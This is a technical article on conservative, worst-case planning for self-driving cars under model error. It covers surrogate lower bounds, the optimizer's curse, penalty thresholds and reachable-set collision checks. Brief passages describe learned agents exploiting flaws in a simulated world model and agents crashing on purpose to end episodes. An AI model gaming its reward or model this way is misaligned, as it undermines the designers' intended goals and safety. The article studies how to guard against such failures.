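# Conservative approximations with guarantees for safe planning under model error

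## Planning with a model that may be wrong

In robotics and control engineering, a planner is a program that chooses a machine's actions by using a model to predict where each option would lead. The model may be a set of equations or a trained neural network, and it never matches the real system exactly. Robust planning accounts for this mismatch by considering a set of possible models and rating each plan by its result under the least favourable one. Calculating that rating exactly usually requires too much computation, so practical methods use an approximation that errs only on the pessimistic side. A plan that avoids collisions under this approximation also avoids them in the real system, as long as the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

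Between 2018 and 2020 Edouard Leurent, Denis Efimov and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, working in Lille with the carmaker Renault, applied this idea at every step from raw observations to driving decisions. One of their test problems is a good introduction to the vocabulary.

### A car at an intersection

In *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020) simulate a car approaching an intersection among other vehicles. The car follows a fixed path, so the planner controls only its speed.

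The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment: two position coordinates, a forward speed and a heading for every vehicle. A scene with the car and three others therefore has sixteen numbers. An *action* is one of three commands (faster, constant speed, slower), which a simple controller turns into acceleration. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. In Leurent's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the car chooses an action about once a second and plans roughly a dozen seconds ahead. With three actions to choose from at each of twelve steps, there are 531,441 possible plans.

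The *reward* scores each state: 1 if the car is at full speed, 0 if it has collided, 0.5 otherwise. Since early rewards count for more than late ones, the planner multiplies the reward at step n by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is 0.9 in this task. The *value* of a plan a is the expected total on the real system:

V(a) = E[R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …]

Here xₙ is the state at step n. A car that stays at full speed forever earns 10, and one that never reaches full speed and never crashes earns 5.

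The planner needs a model of the other drivers to predict the states. Leurent and colleagues give each driver five unknown parameters. Three set how strongly the driver accelerates towards the speed limit, brakes behind a slower car and restores a safe gap; two govern steering back to the lane centre. The planner is not given the drivers' routes either, but it receives every car's exact position because the simulation leaves out sensor errors.

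### Why the best plan is a risky one

A planner can estimate the parameters, guess the routes and plan as if the guess were exact. Engineers call that single best guess the *nominal model*. The difference between its predictions and the real motion is the *model error*. In the simulations, planners that trusted one model sometimes collided. Even a small model error can do disproportionate damage, for two separate reasons.

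Good plans lie at the edge of what is safe. The reward increases with speed but does not depend on clearance, so the best plan passes as close to other cars as it can without touching them. Leurent illustrates this with a car merging into a roundabout. A manoeuvre planned with exact knowledge of the traffic narrowly misses other vehicles, but prediction errors of less than half a metre lead to a collision. A designer could add a penalty for small distances, but would have to tune it for every position and speed. Leurent prefers to derive the safety distance from the planner's uncertainty about the other drivers.

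The other reason is selection, which needs no obstacles. Suppose the errors in the predicted values are pure noise, as often too high as too low. The planner takes the plan with the highest prediction, which may be highest because the plan is good or because its value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen option should on average fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all truly worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

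The effect grows slowly with the number of options. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the highest-scoring of N candidates of similar real quality is overestimated by about σ√(2 log N), if the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For the 531,441 plans at the intersection, this is about five standard deviations. The real figure would be smaller, since plans with the same first actions share much of their error. A better model reduces σ but does not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that choosing a policy and evaluating it with the same estimated model can produce large spurious benefits, even if the model is accurate and has the right form. In its sample of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*, 53 used this method.

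There are many examples of agents exploiting errors in learned models. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a video game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever shooting a fireball, but it didn't work in the real game because it relied on a flaw in the imitation.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tracked how such failures develop within a single search. They tested the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats this for 30 cycles. They executed the current plan after every cycle. In a task of steering through a door in a wall, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 cycles, then fell to 0.39 after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Extending the search to 60 cycles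 lowered the success rate to 0.28. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they ran, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of such problems.

On the wall task, the model's predicted cost was no better than chance at distinguishing plans that failed from plans that worked. Restricting actions to the range of the training data reduced the loss on that task from 52% to 37%, but made no difference when a robot arm had to move a cube.

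More search can also help. Jia and colleagues scored known solutions with the planner's own cost to determine whether the search or the model had caused each failure. In a block-pushing task, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had missed it. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the problem was the model's predictions. The cost separated successes from failures well when computed on real outcomes, but hardly at all when computed on predicted ones. Quadrupling the search improved real outcomes only where the search had been the problem.

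The search is not the only source of over-optimism. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted results were better than its actual results, by nearly the same amount whether it followed gradients or sampled at random. Much of that gap probably comes from training the value estimate in a way that favoured good outcomes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the reverse is true in reality. For problems with finitely many states and a large enough set of policies, even a carefully designed model is exploitable unless it orders all policies just as reality does or ranks them all equal. This result guarantees only that at least one pair is misranked, and that pair may be far from any policy a search would choose,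 so the case for practical danger depends on the experiments.

### Three kinds of error

First, the planner at the intersection may have the wrong parameter values. The true values are unknown but constant. A driver who leaves short gaps in the first second also leaves them in the fifth, so a wrong estimate makes the prediction drift further off in the same direction, but longer observation can narrow the estimate.

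*Disturbances* change from one moment to the next: a gust of wind, a bump, a driver who lifts a foot off the pedal. Past observations do not determine the next one, and the planner can at best work with bounds on their size. Leurent and colleagues put parameters and disturbances into one equation for the rate of change of the state,

dx/dt = A(θ)x + Bu + Dω

where u is the control, ω the disturbance, and θ the vector of unknown parameters inside the matrix A. They assume that the planner knows B and D.

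The equation itself may also have the wrong form. The drivers' steering model describes small deviations from the lane that a driver follows. If the planner assumes the driver will go straight and the driver turns left, no setting of the five parameters reproduces the turn, so estimating them more precisely will not help. Leurent and colleagues handle foreseeable cases by listing one model for every route that each observed vehicle could take. The list does not cover behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as a driver reversing. They warn that decisions based on a wrong structure "could easily lead to dramatic consequences", and ask for thorough validation of the structural assumption in particular.

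The *uncertainty set* is everything the planner treats as possible: a range of parameter values, disturbances up to a certain size, and a list of model structures if there are several. Some papers call it the "ambiguity set".

### The worst case as an objective

Given an uncertainty set, the *robust value* of a plan is the lowest discounted reward it could earn anywhere in the set. For one model structure, with C as the set of possible parameters and Ω as the set of possible disturbance sequences,

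Vʳ(a) = min over θ in C and ω in Ω of [R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …]

The planner then looks for the plan with the highest Vʳ. This objective is called *maximin* because it maximises the minimum value. The order matters because the planner commits to a plan first, and the worst case is the worst one for that plan.

Maximising the worst case can lead to a different plan from maximising the average over the same possibilities. Suppose the car in the intersection task can either cross at full speed or hold back first, and the other driver may or may not yield. Crossing at full speed earns 10 if the driver yields. If not, the car collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, crashes, and earns nothing more. Holding back for three steps at 0.5 each and then driving at full speed earns about 8.6 with either driver. The maximin planner holds back because its worst-case return is then about 8.6 rather than 2.71.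 A planner that maximises the average would cross at full speed even if it assigned a crash a probability of 18%.

A larger crash penalty doesn't reliably stop a planner from risking collisions, because the penalty needed grows as accidents become rarer. Leurent shows this with a choice between merging and waiting. Suppose a successful merge earns a reward of 1, waiting earns 0, and a merge ends in an accident with probability δ. The two options have equal expected reward when the accident penalty is (1 − δ)/δ, which is 99 for a probability of 1% and 999,999 for one in a million. With a smaller penalty, the planner accepts an occasional collision in order to get through faster.

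The maximin objective needs no such penalty and no probabilities inside the set. The lack of probabilities is also a weakness, because a very rare kind of driver counts as much as a typical one. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which drivers the designer includes. If the set contains every conceivable driver, the car may never enter the intersection.

### Why the worst case needs an approximation

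The criterion is much older than its use in self-driving cars. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, trace it to robust control and to work on decision problems with finitely many states. Robust control mainly studies how to keep linear systems stable under bounded uncertainty. Finite-state decision problems are the standard setting of reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act from rewards. Robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, studies the same worst-case form for decisions in general. Each field found cases that it could solve, but these do not include the problems where the fields intersect.

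Control theory has its neatest solutions when the objective is quadratic, meaning the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target. This suits a machine that has to follow a set path. A collision reward has a different shape, because a car can safely pass well ahead of another car or well behind it, but would crash if it took the average of those two paths.

When there are finitely many states, dynamic programming computes the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended it to uncertain models under a condition called rectangularity. Roughly, this means that the choice of worst model in one state must not restrict the choice in another. Real drivers violate this condition because the same person, with the same habits, is driving in every state. Dynamic programming also needs a finite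 table of states, which can't hold every combination of sixteen continuous numbers.

The remaining option is brute force, which means finding the worst combination of parameters and disturbances for each of half a million plans. With three other cars, each search covers fifteen continuous parameters and a disturbance for every step, and the reward jumps wherever two vehicles touch. Leurent and colleagues call the problem intractable for general rewards, and they approximate it.

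Simulating a thousand random drivers and taking the worst result can make a plan look safer than it is, because the sample may miss the one driver who would have caused a crash. This estimate is never below the robust value, which is the worst result over all drivers, and may be well above it. Searching over many plans makes the error worse, since the search favours plans whose bad cases the sample happened to miss.

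A *conservative* approximation errs low instead. Leurent and colleagues had already proposed one in 2019, a *surrogate value* V̂ʳ that a computer can evaluate and that never exceeds the robust value. If V̂ʳ is too low, the car passes up a gap it could have used and loses a few seconds, whereas an approximation that is too high may lead the planner to approve a plan that ends in a collision.

This kind of lower bound holds for every plan at once, so it also holds for whichever plan the search returns, however long the search runs. An estimate that is only right on average may not remain reliable after this selection. The search can still overrate a plan relative to the others, but only because its bound is less pessimistic than theirs. The chosen plan still earns at least its lower bound, as long as the real system lies inside the uncertainty set.

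## How the approximate, robust and true values are ordered

The case for planning with the surrogate value rests on two inequalities. For every plan u,

V̂ʳ(u) ≤ Vʳ(u) ≤ V(u)

The right-hand inequality requires the real system to be in the planner's set of possible systems. Leurent and colleagues proved the left-hand inequality in 2019 and the whole chain in 2020. The two inequalities depend on different assumptions, so one can fail while the other holds.

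### The pessimistic reward

To compute the surrogate value, the planner first predicts a lower and an upper limit for every state variable at each step n. These limits form a box, Xₙ(u), which depends on the plan u because other drivers react to what the car does. The box must have the *inclusion property*, meaning that it contains the state at step n for every model and every disturbance sequence in the uncertainty set.

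The *pessimistic reward* is the lowest reward anywhere in the box:

R̲ₙ(u) = min over x in Xₙ(u) of R(x)

In the intersection task, it is 0 if any state in the box is a collision, 1 if the car is at full speed and collision-free in all of them, and 0.5 otherwise. The surrogate value is the discounted sum:

V̂ʳ(u) = R̲₀(u) + γR̲₁(u) + γ²R̲₂(u) + …

A computer can't add infinitely many terms, so the 2019 version stops the sum at a fixed horizon. The result is still a lower bound because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the omitted terms could only have increased the total. With a discount factor of 0.9 and twelve steps, the omitted terms add up to at most 2.82, out of a maximum total of 10. If rewards could be negative, the omitted terms might include losses, and the designer would have to subtract the largest possible loss from the result to keep it a lower bound.

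### Proof of the two inequalities

Take any plan u, any parameters θ in the set C and any disturbance sequence ω in the set Ω. Together they produce a sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. By the inclusion property, each xₙ lies in the box Xₙ(u), so R(xₙ) is at least R̲ₙ(u). Multiplying by γⁿ, which is positive, and adding up the steps gives

R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + … ≥ V̂ʳ(u)

The right-hand side does not depend on θ or ω, so the inequality also holds for the combination of θ and ω that minimizes the left-hand side. That minimum is Vʳ(u), which proves the first inequality.

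The only assumption so far is the inclusion property. The reward can have any shape, including jumps, and the real system need not belong to the uncertainty set, since both values are computed over that set. The inequality can fail if the boxes are too small, for instance because the planner drew them around a sample of simulated trajectories.

The second inequality, Vʳ(u) ≤ V(u), holds if the real parameters lie in C and the real disturbances stay within their bounds. Every real run is then one of the combinations over which Vʳ takes its minimum, so it yields at least Vʳ(u). The true value V(u) is the average over these runs, so it is also at least Vʳ(u).

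When the planner estimates C from data, C may not contain the real parameters. Leurent and colleagues construct C so that it contains them with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. The second inequality, and with it the comparison between V̂ʳ and V, therefore holds with at least this probability, although their theorem omits this qualifier. If an unlucky series of measurements produces a set that misses the real parameters, the proof guarantees nothing about the plan's real performance.

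Their appendix gives δ = 0.9 for the experiments. Taken literally, this guarantees only a 10% chance that the set contains the real parameters. But the paper calls δ itself the confidence level in several places, so they probably meant 90%.

The probability δ does not cover the disturbances, whose bounds the planner must know in advance. In their experiments, Leurent and colleagues drew the disturbances uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, so this assumption held by construction. The measurement noise was Gaussian and so unbounded, but it only affects the parameter estimate, where δ already allows for errors.

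### A numerical example

Suppose the uncertainty set contains just two models, there are no disturbances, and plan A lasts three steps. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.99 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.648 = 1.948 |
| Lower reward at each step | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.18 + 0.648 = 1.228 |

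The robust value is the lower of the two totals, 1.948. If the boxes add no further pessimism, the surrogate value is 1.228. The true value is 1.99 if model 1 is real and 1.948 if model 2 is real, so the chain holds in both cases.

If neither model is right and the real system earns 0.3 at every step, the plan earns 0.813 in total. The surrogate value is still below the robust value, but the plan earns less than both because the real system lies outside the set.

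The surrogate value is low because a sum of minima never exceeds the minimum of the sums. Each model's reward at a given step is at least the lowest reward at that step, so each model's total is at least the total of the lowest rewards. The sum of minima equals the minimum of the sums only if a single model gives the lowest reward at every step. In the example, 1.228 combines model 2's first reward, model 1's second and model 2's third, as if the other driver changed habits every second.

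With only two models, the planner could keep a separate total for each and take the lower one at the end, which gives exactly 1.948. Leurent and colleagues do this for a finite list of models, such as the possible routes through the intersection. A continuous range of parameters contains infinitely many models, so the planner cannot keep a total for each and takes the minimum at every step instead.

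Reversing the order of the maximum over plans and the minimum over models can also be dangerous, because it can overestimate the robust value. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left earns 1 under model 1 and 0 under model 2, and passing on the right does the reverse. A planner that finds the best plan for each model separately, and then takes the lower of the two best values, gets 1. But each plan earns 0 under one of the models, so the highest robust value is 0. Leurent and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind. To avoid the error, the planner must find each complete plan's minimum value over the models, and then choose the plan with the highest minimum.

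### Where the surrogate value loses accuracy

The gap between the surrogate value and the robust value is often called *slack*. Leurent and colleagues list three approximations that cause it.

**The enclosing interval.** The set of states the system can reach may have a complicated shape, and the box around it includes states that no model produces. For example, if another vehicle is somewhere on the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (10, 10), with distances in metres, the smallest box around that line is the whole square. A car waiting at the corner (10, 0) is about 7 metres from the nearest point the vehicle could occupy, but the pessimistic reward counts a collision because the corner is in the box.

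**Fixed parameters treated as if they varied.** A driver's habits are constant in the model, but the equations that compute the boxes let the parameters take a new value in C at every moment. For example, a state might start at 1 and be multiplied at each step by an unknown θ between −1 and 1. If θ is constant, the state after two steps is θ², which cannot be negative, but if θ can change between steps, the state can be anything from −1 to 1. A planner that allows such changes has to count the reward of negative states at the second step, even though no constant θ leads to them.

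**The stepwise minimum.** This approximation accounts for the whole gap in the numerical example: 0.72, or 37% of the robust value.

The 2019 version had only two of these sources, because it defined the surrogate value with the smallest possible box for constant parameters. The 2020 version uses the box that the prediction equations actually produce.

Researchers on finite-state decision problems have known about the second approximation since at least 2005. Iyengar called uncertainty *static* if the unknown quantities keep one value throughout and *dynamic* if they can change at every step. The dynamic worst case is never better than the static one, because quantities that can change can also stay constant. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a passage in which Iyengar accepts that the static version fits estimation errors better, but uses the dynamic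 one because finding the best policy for the static version is NP-hard.

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites Iyengar's result that the substitution does not change the optimal value if the uncertainty is rectangular, but the drivers at the intersection violate that condition.

Slack can also change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose plan B earns 0.5 at every step under both models, so its surrogate, robust and true values are all 1.355. Plan A has a higher robust value, 1.948, but its surrogate value is only 1.228. The planner therefore chooses B and loses at least 0.593 in true value.

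### Why the bound survives the search

Let û be the plan with the highest surrogate value among all those the search examined. The chain holds for every plan, so it holds for û:

V(û) ≥ V̂ʳ(û) = the highest surrogate value found

A longer search never lowers this guaranteed minimum, but it may lower the true value. If the search finds A and then replaces it with B, the minimum rises from 1.228 to 1.355 while the true value falls from 1.948 or 1.99 to 1.355. Tian and colleagues also saw success rates fall during longer searches, but here the guaranteed minimum limits how far the true value can fall.

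An unbiased estimate has no such limit and suffers from the optimizer's curse, for which there is a short proof. Let W(u) be an estimate whose average is V(u) for each plan. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, a case of Jensen's inequality, so

E[max W(u)] ≥ max E[W(u)] = max V(u)

The left-hand side is the average prediction for the chosen plan, and the right-hand side is the true value of the best plan. The chosen plan's true value cannot exceed the best plan's, so on average it is no higher than the prediction and usually lower. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the same argument to choosing the decision with the lowest estimated cost.

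Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an extreme example with 1,000 actions, each with a reward of either 0 or 1. The first action yields 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 trials of it. Each of the others yields 1 with probability 0.01 and has been tried once. Although the sample mean is an unbiased estimate for every action, choosing the action with the highest mean almost always selects a poor one. Among the 999 actions tried once, at least one almost certainly yielded 1 and so has a mean of 1, while the good action's mean is almost certainly slightly below 1. The good action is almost always selected if the choice is based on the highest lower confidence bound instead, because a single trial supports only a very low bound.

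A planner could try to estimate the selection bias and subtract it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomised experiments, shows that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. Even if a correction makes predictions right on average, some plans will earn less than predicted.

#### One uncertainty set or a separate bound for each plan

The bound still holds for the plan that the optimiser selects because a single event, the real system lying in the uncertainty set, makes the inequality true for all plans at once. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the general form for decisions under an unknown probability distribution. If the set contains the true distribution with probability 1 − η, then with at least that probability the worst-case expected loss is an upper bound on the true expected loss for every decision,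 including the one that the optimiser picks. The inequality points the other way here because they work with losses. The planner can therefore use the same data to build the set and to choose the plan without invalidating the bound.

Bounds that hold for one plan at a time are weaker. Suppose each of the 531,441 plans at the intersection has its own lower bound with a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, up to 5,314 of these bounds could be wrong, and the search tends to select plans whose bounds are too high. To keep the total risk at 1% without further assumptions, the planner can divide that risk among the plans, so that each bound has about a 1 in 53 million chance of being wrong. If the errors are Gaussian, the margin below each estimate then grows from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations. For continuous decisions, the planner would first have to cover the range with a grid, whose size grows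 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The separate bounds have an advantage because a set that contains the whole truth can require a lot of data. One common type of set includes every distribution within a certain distance of the observed data. Kuhn and colleagues report that halving this distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples when the uncertain quantity has d > 2 dimensions, which is 1,024 times as many for ten dimensions. Methods based on bounds for individual decisions can avoid this growth. Leurent and colleagues avoid it instead by assuming an equation with a limited number of unknown parameters, so their guarantee depends on that equation having the right form.

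#### A valid bound can still be useless

If rewards cannot be negative, a surrogate value of 0 for every plan satisfies the inequalities but does not help the planner choose between plans. Buckman and colleagues similarly point out that subtracting a large constant from every estimate can turn the estimates into lower bounds but leaves their order unchanged. Pessimism improves the choice only if it lowers the estimates more for plans whose results are less certain.

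How much the planner can lose through slack depends on the best plan. Let u* be the plan with the highest true value, and suppose the search has found the highest surrogate value over all plans. Then V(û) ≥ V̂ʳ(û) ≥ V̂ʳ(u*), and therefore

V(u*) − V(û) ≤ V(u*) − V̂ʳ(u*)

The planner loses at most the amount by which the surrogate underestimates the best plan's value. If model 1 is the true model, plan A is worth 1.99 and its surrogate value is 1.228, so the loss cannot exceed 0.762. The actual loss from choosing B is 0.635. Severely underestimating bad plans does no harm, because the planner should not choose them anyway.

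Buckman and colleagues prove a more general bound for any approximate objective. The bound has two terms. The first is small if at least one good plan is not badly underrated, and the second is the largest overestimate among all plans. If the objective never exceeds the true value, the second term disappears, so the planner no longer needs accurate information about every plan.

### A bound on every run and a bound on the average

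Leurent and colleagues define the true value V as an average over disturbances. Their proof shows that every run, not just the average, earns at least V̂ʳ(u) if the real parameters lie in the set and the disturbances stay within their bounds. This holds because the robust value assumes the worst disturbance sequence.

The difference between a lower bound on the average and a lower bound on every run matters when failures are rare. Suppose a plan to cross the intersection at full speed earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run the other driver does not yield and the car crashes after earning 2.71. The average is about 9.93, so 9.9 would be a correct lower bound on the average despite the crash. A lower bound on every run could not be higher than 2.71.

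Much of the related theory bounds the average outcome. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) define the uncertainty set as a set of plausible transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. The worst case is the least favourable probabilities in that set, and outcomes still vary by chance from run to run. The expected losses in the theorem of Kuhn and colleagues are also averages. They describe this approach as a response to the concern that planning for the worst individual outcome can be too conservative. An average is a reasonable target for fuel consumption or travel time, where a good day can offset a bad one, but a poor target for collisions.

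The estimated set contains the real parameters with probability 1 − δ. When it does, the bound holds on every run, not just on average, so δ is not the share of runs that will fall below the bound. If a hundred cars planned with the same estimated set for the same drivers, the guarantee would cover either all of them or none.

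## When a lower bound on value rules out a collision

The surrogate value guarantees a minimum total reward, but safety depends on whether a collision ever happens. In a remark after their theorem, Leurent and colleagues write that if no "bad event", such as a collision, happens according to the surrogate objective, none will happen when the real system executes the plan. This is correct if it means that no predicted box contains a collision, but not if it means that V̂ʳ is high, because a discounted sum can be high even when one of its terms comes from a collision.

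### A high value can include a collision

In the intersection task, a plan that keeps the car at full speed forever, apart from one collision at step 5, loses only that step's discounted reward and earns

10 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 9.41

A plan that never reaches full speed and never collides earns 5, so a planner that looks only at the value chooses the plan that collides. Better predictions would not change this. If the uncertainty set contained only the exact model and every box shrank to a point, the surrogate, robust and true values would all be equal, and the colliding plan would still have the higher value.

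The figure of 9.41 assumes that the car keeps earning rewards after the collision. The published reward is ambiguous on this point because it gives 0 to a car that "has collided", which could mean only at the moment of collision or permanently afterwards. If a crash ends all reward, the plan earns only 4.10, less than the cautious plan. Even then, a full-speed plan that crashes at step 7 earns 5.22, so the planner would choose it over the cautious plan.

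The inclusion property rules out collisions when no box Xₙ(u) contains a collision state, because the real state at step n lies in Xₙ(u). This argument needs the same assumptions as the bound on the true value, but it doesn't use the reward or the discount factor.

In the driving task, a plan meets this condition if all its pessimistic rewards are at least 0.5. Their sum no longer shows whether one of them was 0.

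### How high the value must be

A high value can still certify safety if a collision ends all reward. A run whose first collision comes at step k then earns at most 1 at each of the steps 0 to k − 1, which adds up to

1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

This limit rises with k, so a run with a collision at or before step h earns at most (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ). Since every run earns at least V̂ʳ(u), no run can collide up to and including step h if

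V̂ʳ(u) > (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ)

The cautious plan never collides, but its value of 5 is only enough to rule out a collision for six steps, because it is above the threshold of 4.69 for h = 6 and below the threshold of 5.22 for h = 7. Ruling out a collision at every future step would require a value of 10, which only a car that is always at full speed can earn.

The condition is just as restrictive for a planner that stops the sum at a fixed horizon. Over twelve steps, numbered 0 to 11, a car can earn at most 7.18, and it has to earn more than 6.86 to rule out a collision at any of them. So it can be below full speed at only one step, and no earlier than step 5. Even a safe plan would fail this test if it braked for two seconds to let someone pass.

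The surrogate must also account for rewards ending at a collision. The prediction equations of Leurent and colleagues do not model contact between vehicles, so a predicted car can drive straight through another one. If the box at step 5 contains a collision and the later boxes do not, a planner that keeps adding rewards may compute a value of 9.41 for a run that earns 4.10. To keep the surrogate a lower bound, the planner has to set all pessimistic rewards to 0 from the first box that contains a collision.

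### How large a penalty must be

The designer can instead subtract a penalty P from the reward whenever a collision occurs. Suppose the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the car keeps earning them after a collision. A plan that collides at or before step h then earns at most 1/(1 − γ) − γʰP, while a collision-free plan earns at least 0. Every collision-free plan therefore ranks above every plan that collides by step h if

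P > 1/((1 − γ)γʰ)

For a discount factor of 0.9 and a horizon of 20 steps, the penalty must exceed about 82, which is eight times the highest possible total reward. In the driving task about 41 is enough, because a collision-free car earns at least 5.

| Last step covered (h) | Value needed if a crash ends all reward | Penalty needed if reward continues |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.69 | 18.8 |
| 12 | 7.18 | 35.4 |
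| 20 | 8.78 | 82.3 |
| 40 | 9.85 | 677 |

A planner using the surrogate would subtract the penalty whenever a box contains a collision. Any plan with a surrogate value of at least 0 is then free of collisions up to step h. Rare accidents do not require a larger penalty, because a worst-case planner treats a possible collision as certain. This does not rule out collisions after step h. With a penalty of 83, a crash at step 40 reduces the value by only 1.2, so a full-speed plan that ends this way still has a higher value than the cautious plan.

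Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar condition for crashes that end the ordinary reward. In their version, the agent receives −C at every step after a crash, where

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest possible time between a crash becoming unavoidable and the crash itself. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 20, C must exceed about 7.2 per step, equivalent to a single penalty of about 72.

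Thomas and colleagues use a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and their pessimistic value assumes the worst state in that set. They prove that the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe if the set always contains the real next state and some action has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). Far from the training data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this value. In their experiments, they averaged over several models instead of taking the minimum because this worked better, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they tested.

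Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that for deterministic systems some finite penalty is always large enough if the time to failure has such a limit. In theory, larger penalties do no harm because they leave the best safe behaviour unchanged, but in numerical work very large ones can impair exploration and make the problem hard to solve accurately. The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure, so a planner that discounts the future heavily may need a very large one.

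Penalties in software can be much smaller. In Leurent's simulator, the current code for the intersection task (Farama's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*) gives a crash a default reward of −5 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that drives at full speed for four steps and then crashes earns about 0.16, while one that stays below 7 metres per second and does not reach its exit in time earns 0.

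Negative rewards can give an agent a reason to crash. Farama's *Rewards*, a page of the simulator's documentation, warns that an agent may crash deliberately to end an episode early if it would otherwise keep losing reward. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which every move carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy is to go there. The agent heads for the goal only if that penalty is greater than 2.

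Penalties are also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, the designer's risk limit allows an agent to take a dangerous action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the best policy always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0% to 100% is equally good, so optimisation does not single out 10%.

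### Testing the predicted sets directly

Thresholds and penalties are unnecessary if the planner tests the predicted sets themselves. The boxes give the positions of the vehicles' centres, so the planner first has to enlarge them by the vehicles' dimensions. Let Yᵢ,ₙ be the set of all points that vehicle i could cover at step n, given every position and heading in its box, and let i = 0 stand for the planner's own car. The plan passes if

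Y₀,ₙ ∩ Yᵢ,ₙ = ∅ for every other vehicle i and every step n

and if Y₀,ₙ does not touch any fixed obstacle. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses the same intersection test between vehicles, along with limits on each vehicle's own state.

Enlarging the position boxes to account for vehicle size can change whether a collision is ruled out. In Farama's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, vehicles are 5 metres long and 2 metres wide. Suppose the car's centre will be between 0 and 2 metres along a lane, and the centre of the car ahead between 6 and 9 metres. The two intervals are 4 metres apart, but the front of the first car could be at 4.5 metres and the rear of the second at 3.5. If the headings are unknown, the planner can extend each position box by 2.69 metres in every direction, the distance from a vehicle's centre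 to its corner.

The set for each of the other vehicles must cover everything that vehicle might do, because a planner that tested its own set against only the most likely positions would again be relying on a nominal model. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, predicts the regions that other road users could occupy and removes colliding states from the car's reachable set. Its guarantee covers only behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules, so it may not cover a driver who runs a red light.

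The prediction must hold for all vehicles and time steps together, because an error for one vehicle at one step can lead to a collision. *FloCOS* (2026), which uses a learned model to predict the areas that surrounding vehicles will occupy, counts a vehicle as covered only if its real area lies inside the predicted one at every step up to the horizon.

The planner must also complete the whole safety check before relying on it, because the result is not sound otherwise. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a check for moving vehicles that refines its sets while time remains. The planner can stop this refinement early, but the sets will be larger and it may reject a safe plan.

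### Collisions between time steps

The inclusion property of Leurent and colleagues covers every moment, but their surrogate value adds up rewards only at discrete steps. If the steps are one second apart, a collision can happen between them. At 9 metres per second, a car 5 metres long takes 0.78 seconds to clear a crossing lane 2 metres wide. Two such cars on crossing paths could both enter the shared area just after one step and leave it before the next. The predicted states at both steps would be collision-free, even though the cars had crashed.

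Newer planning methods have the same limitation. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) proves safety for constraints that apply throughout the look-ahead period, but its implementation enforces them only at sampled times, so it does not rule out violations in between. *Box-iLQR* (2026) notes that safe endpoints do not generally guarantee a safe path between them.

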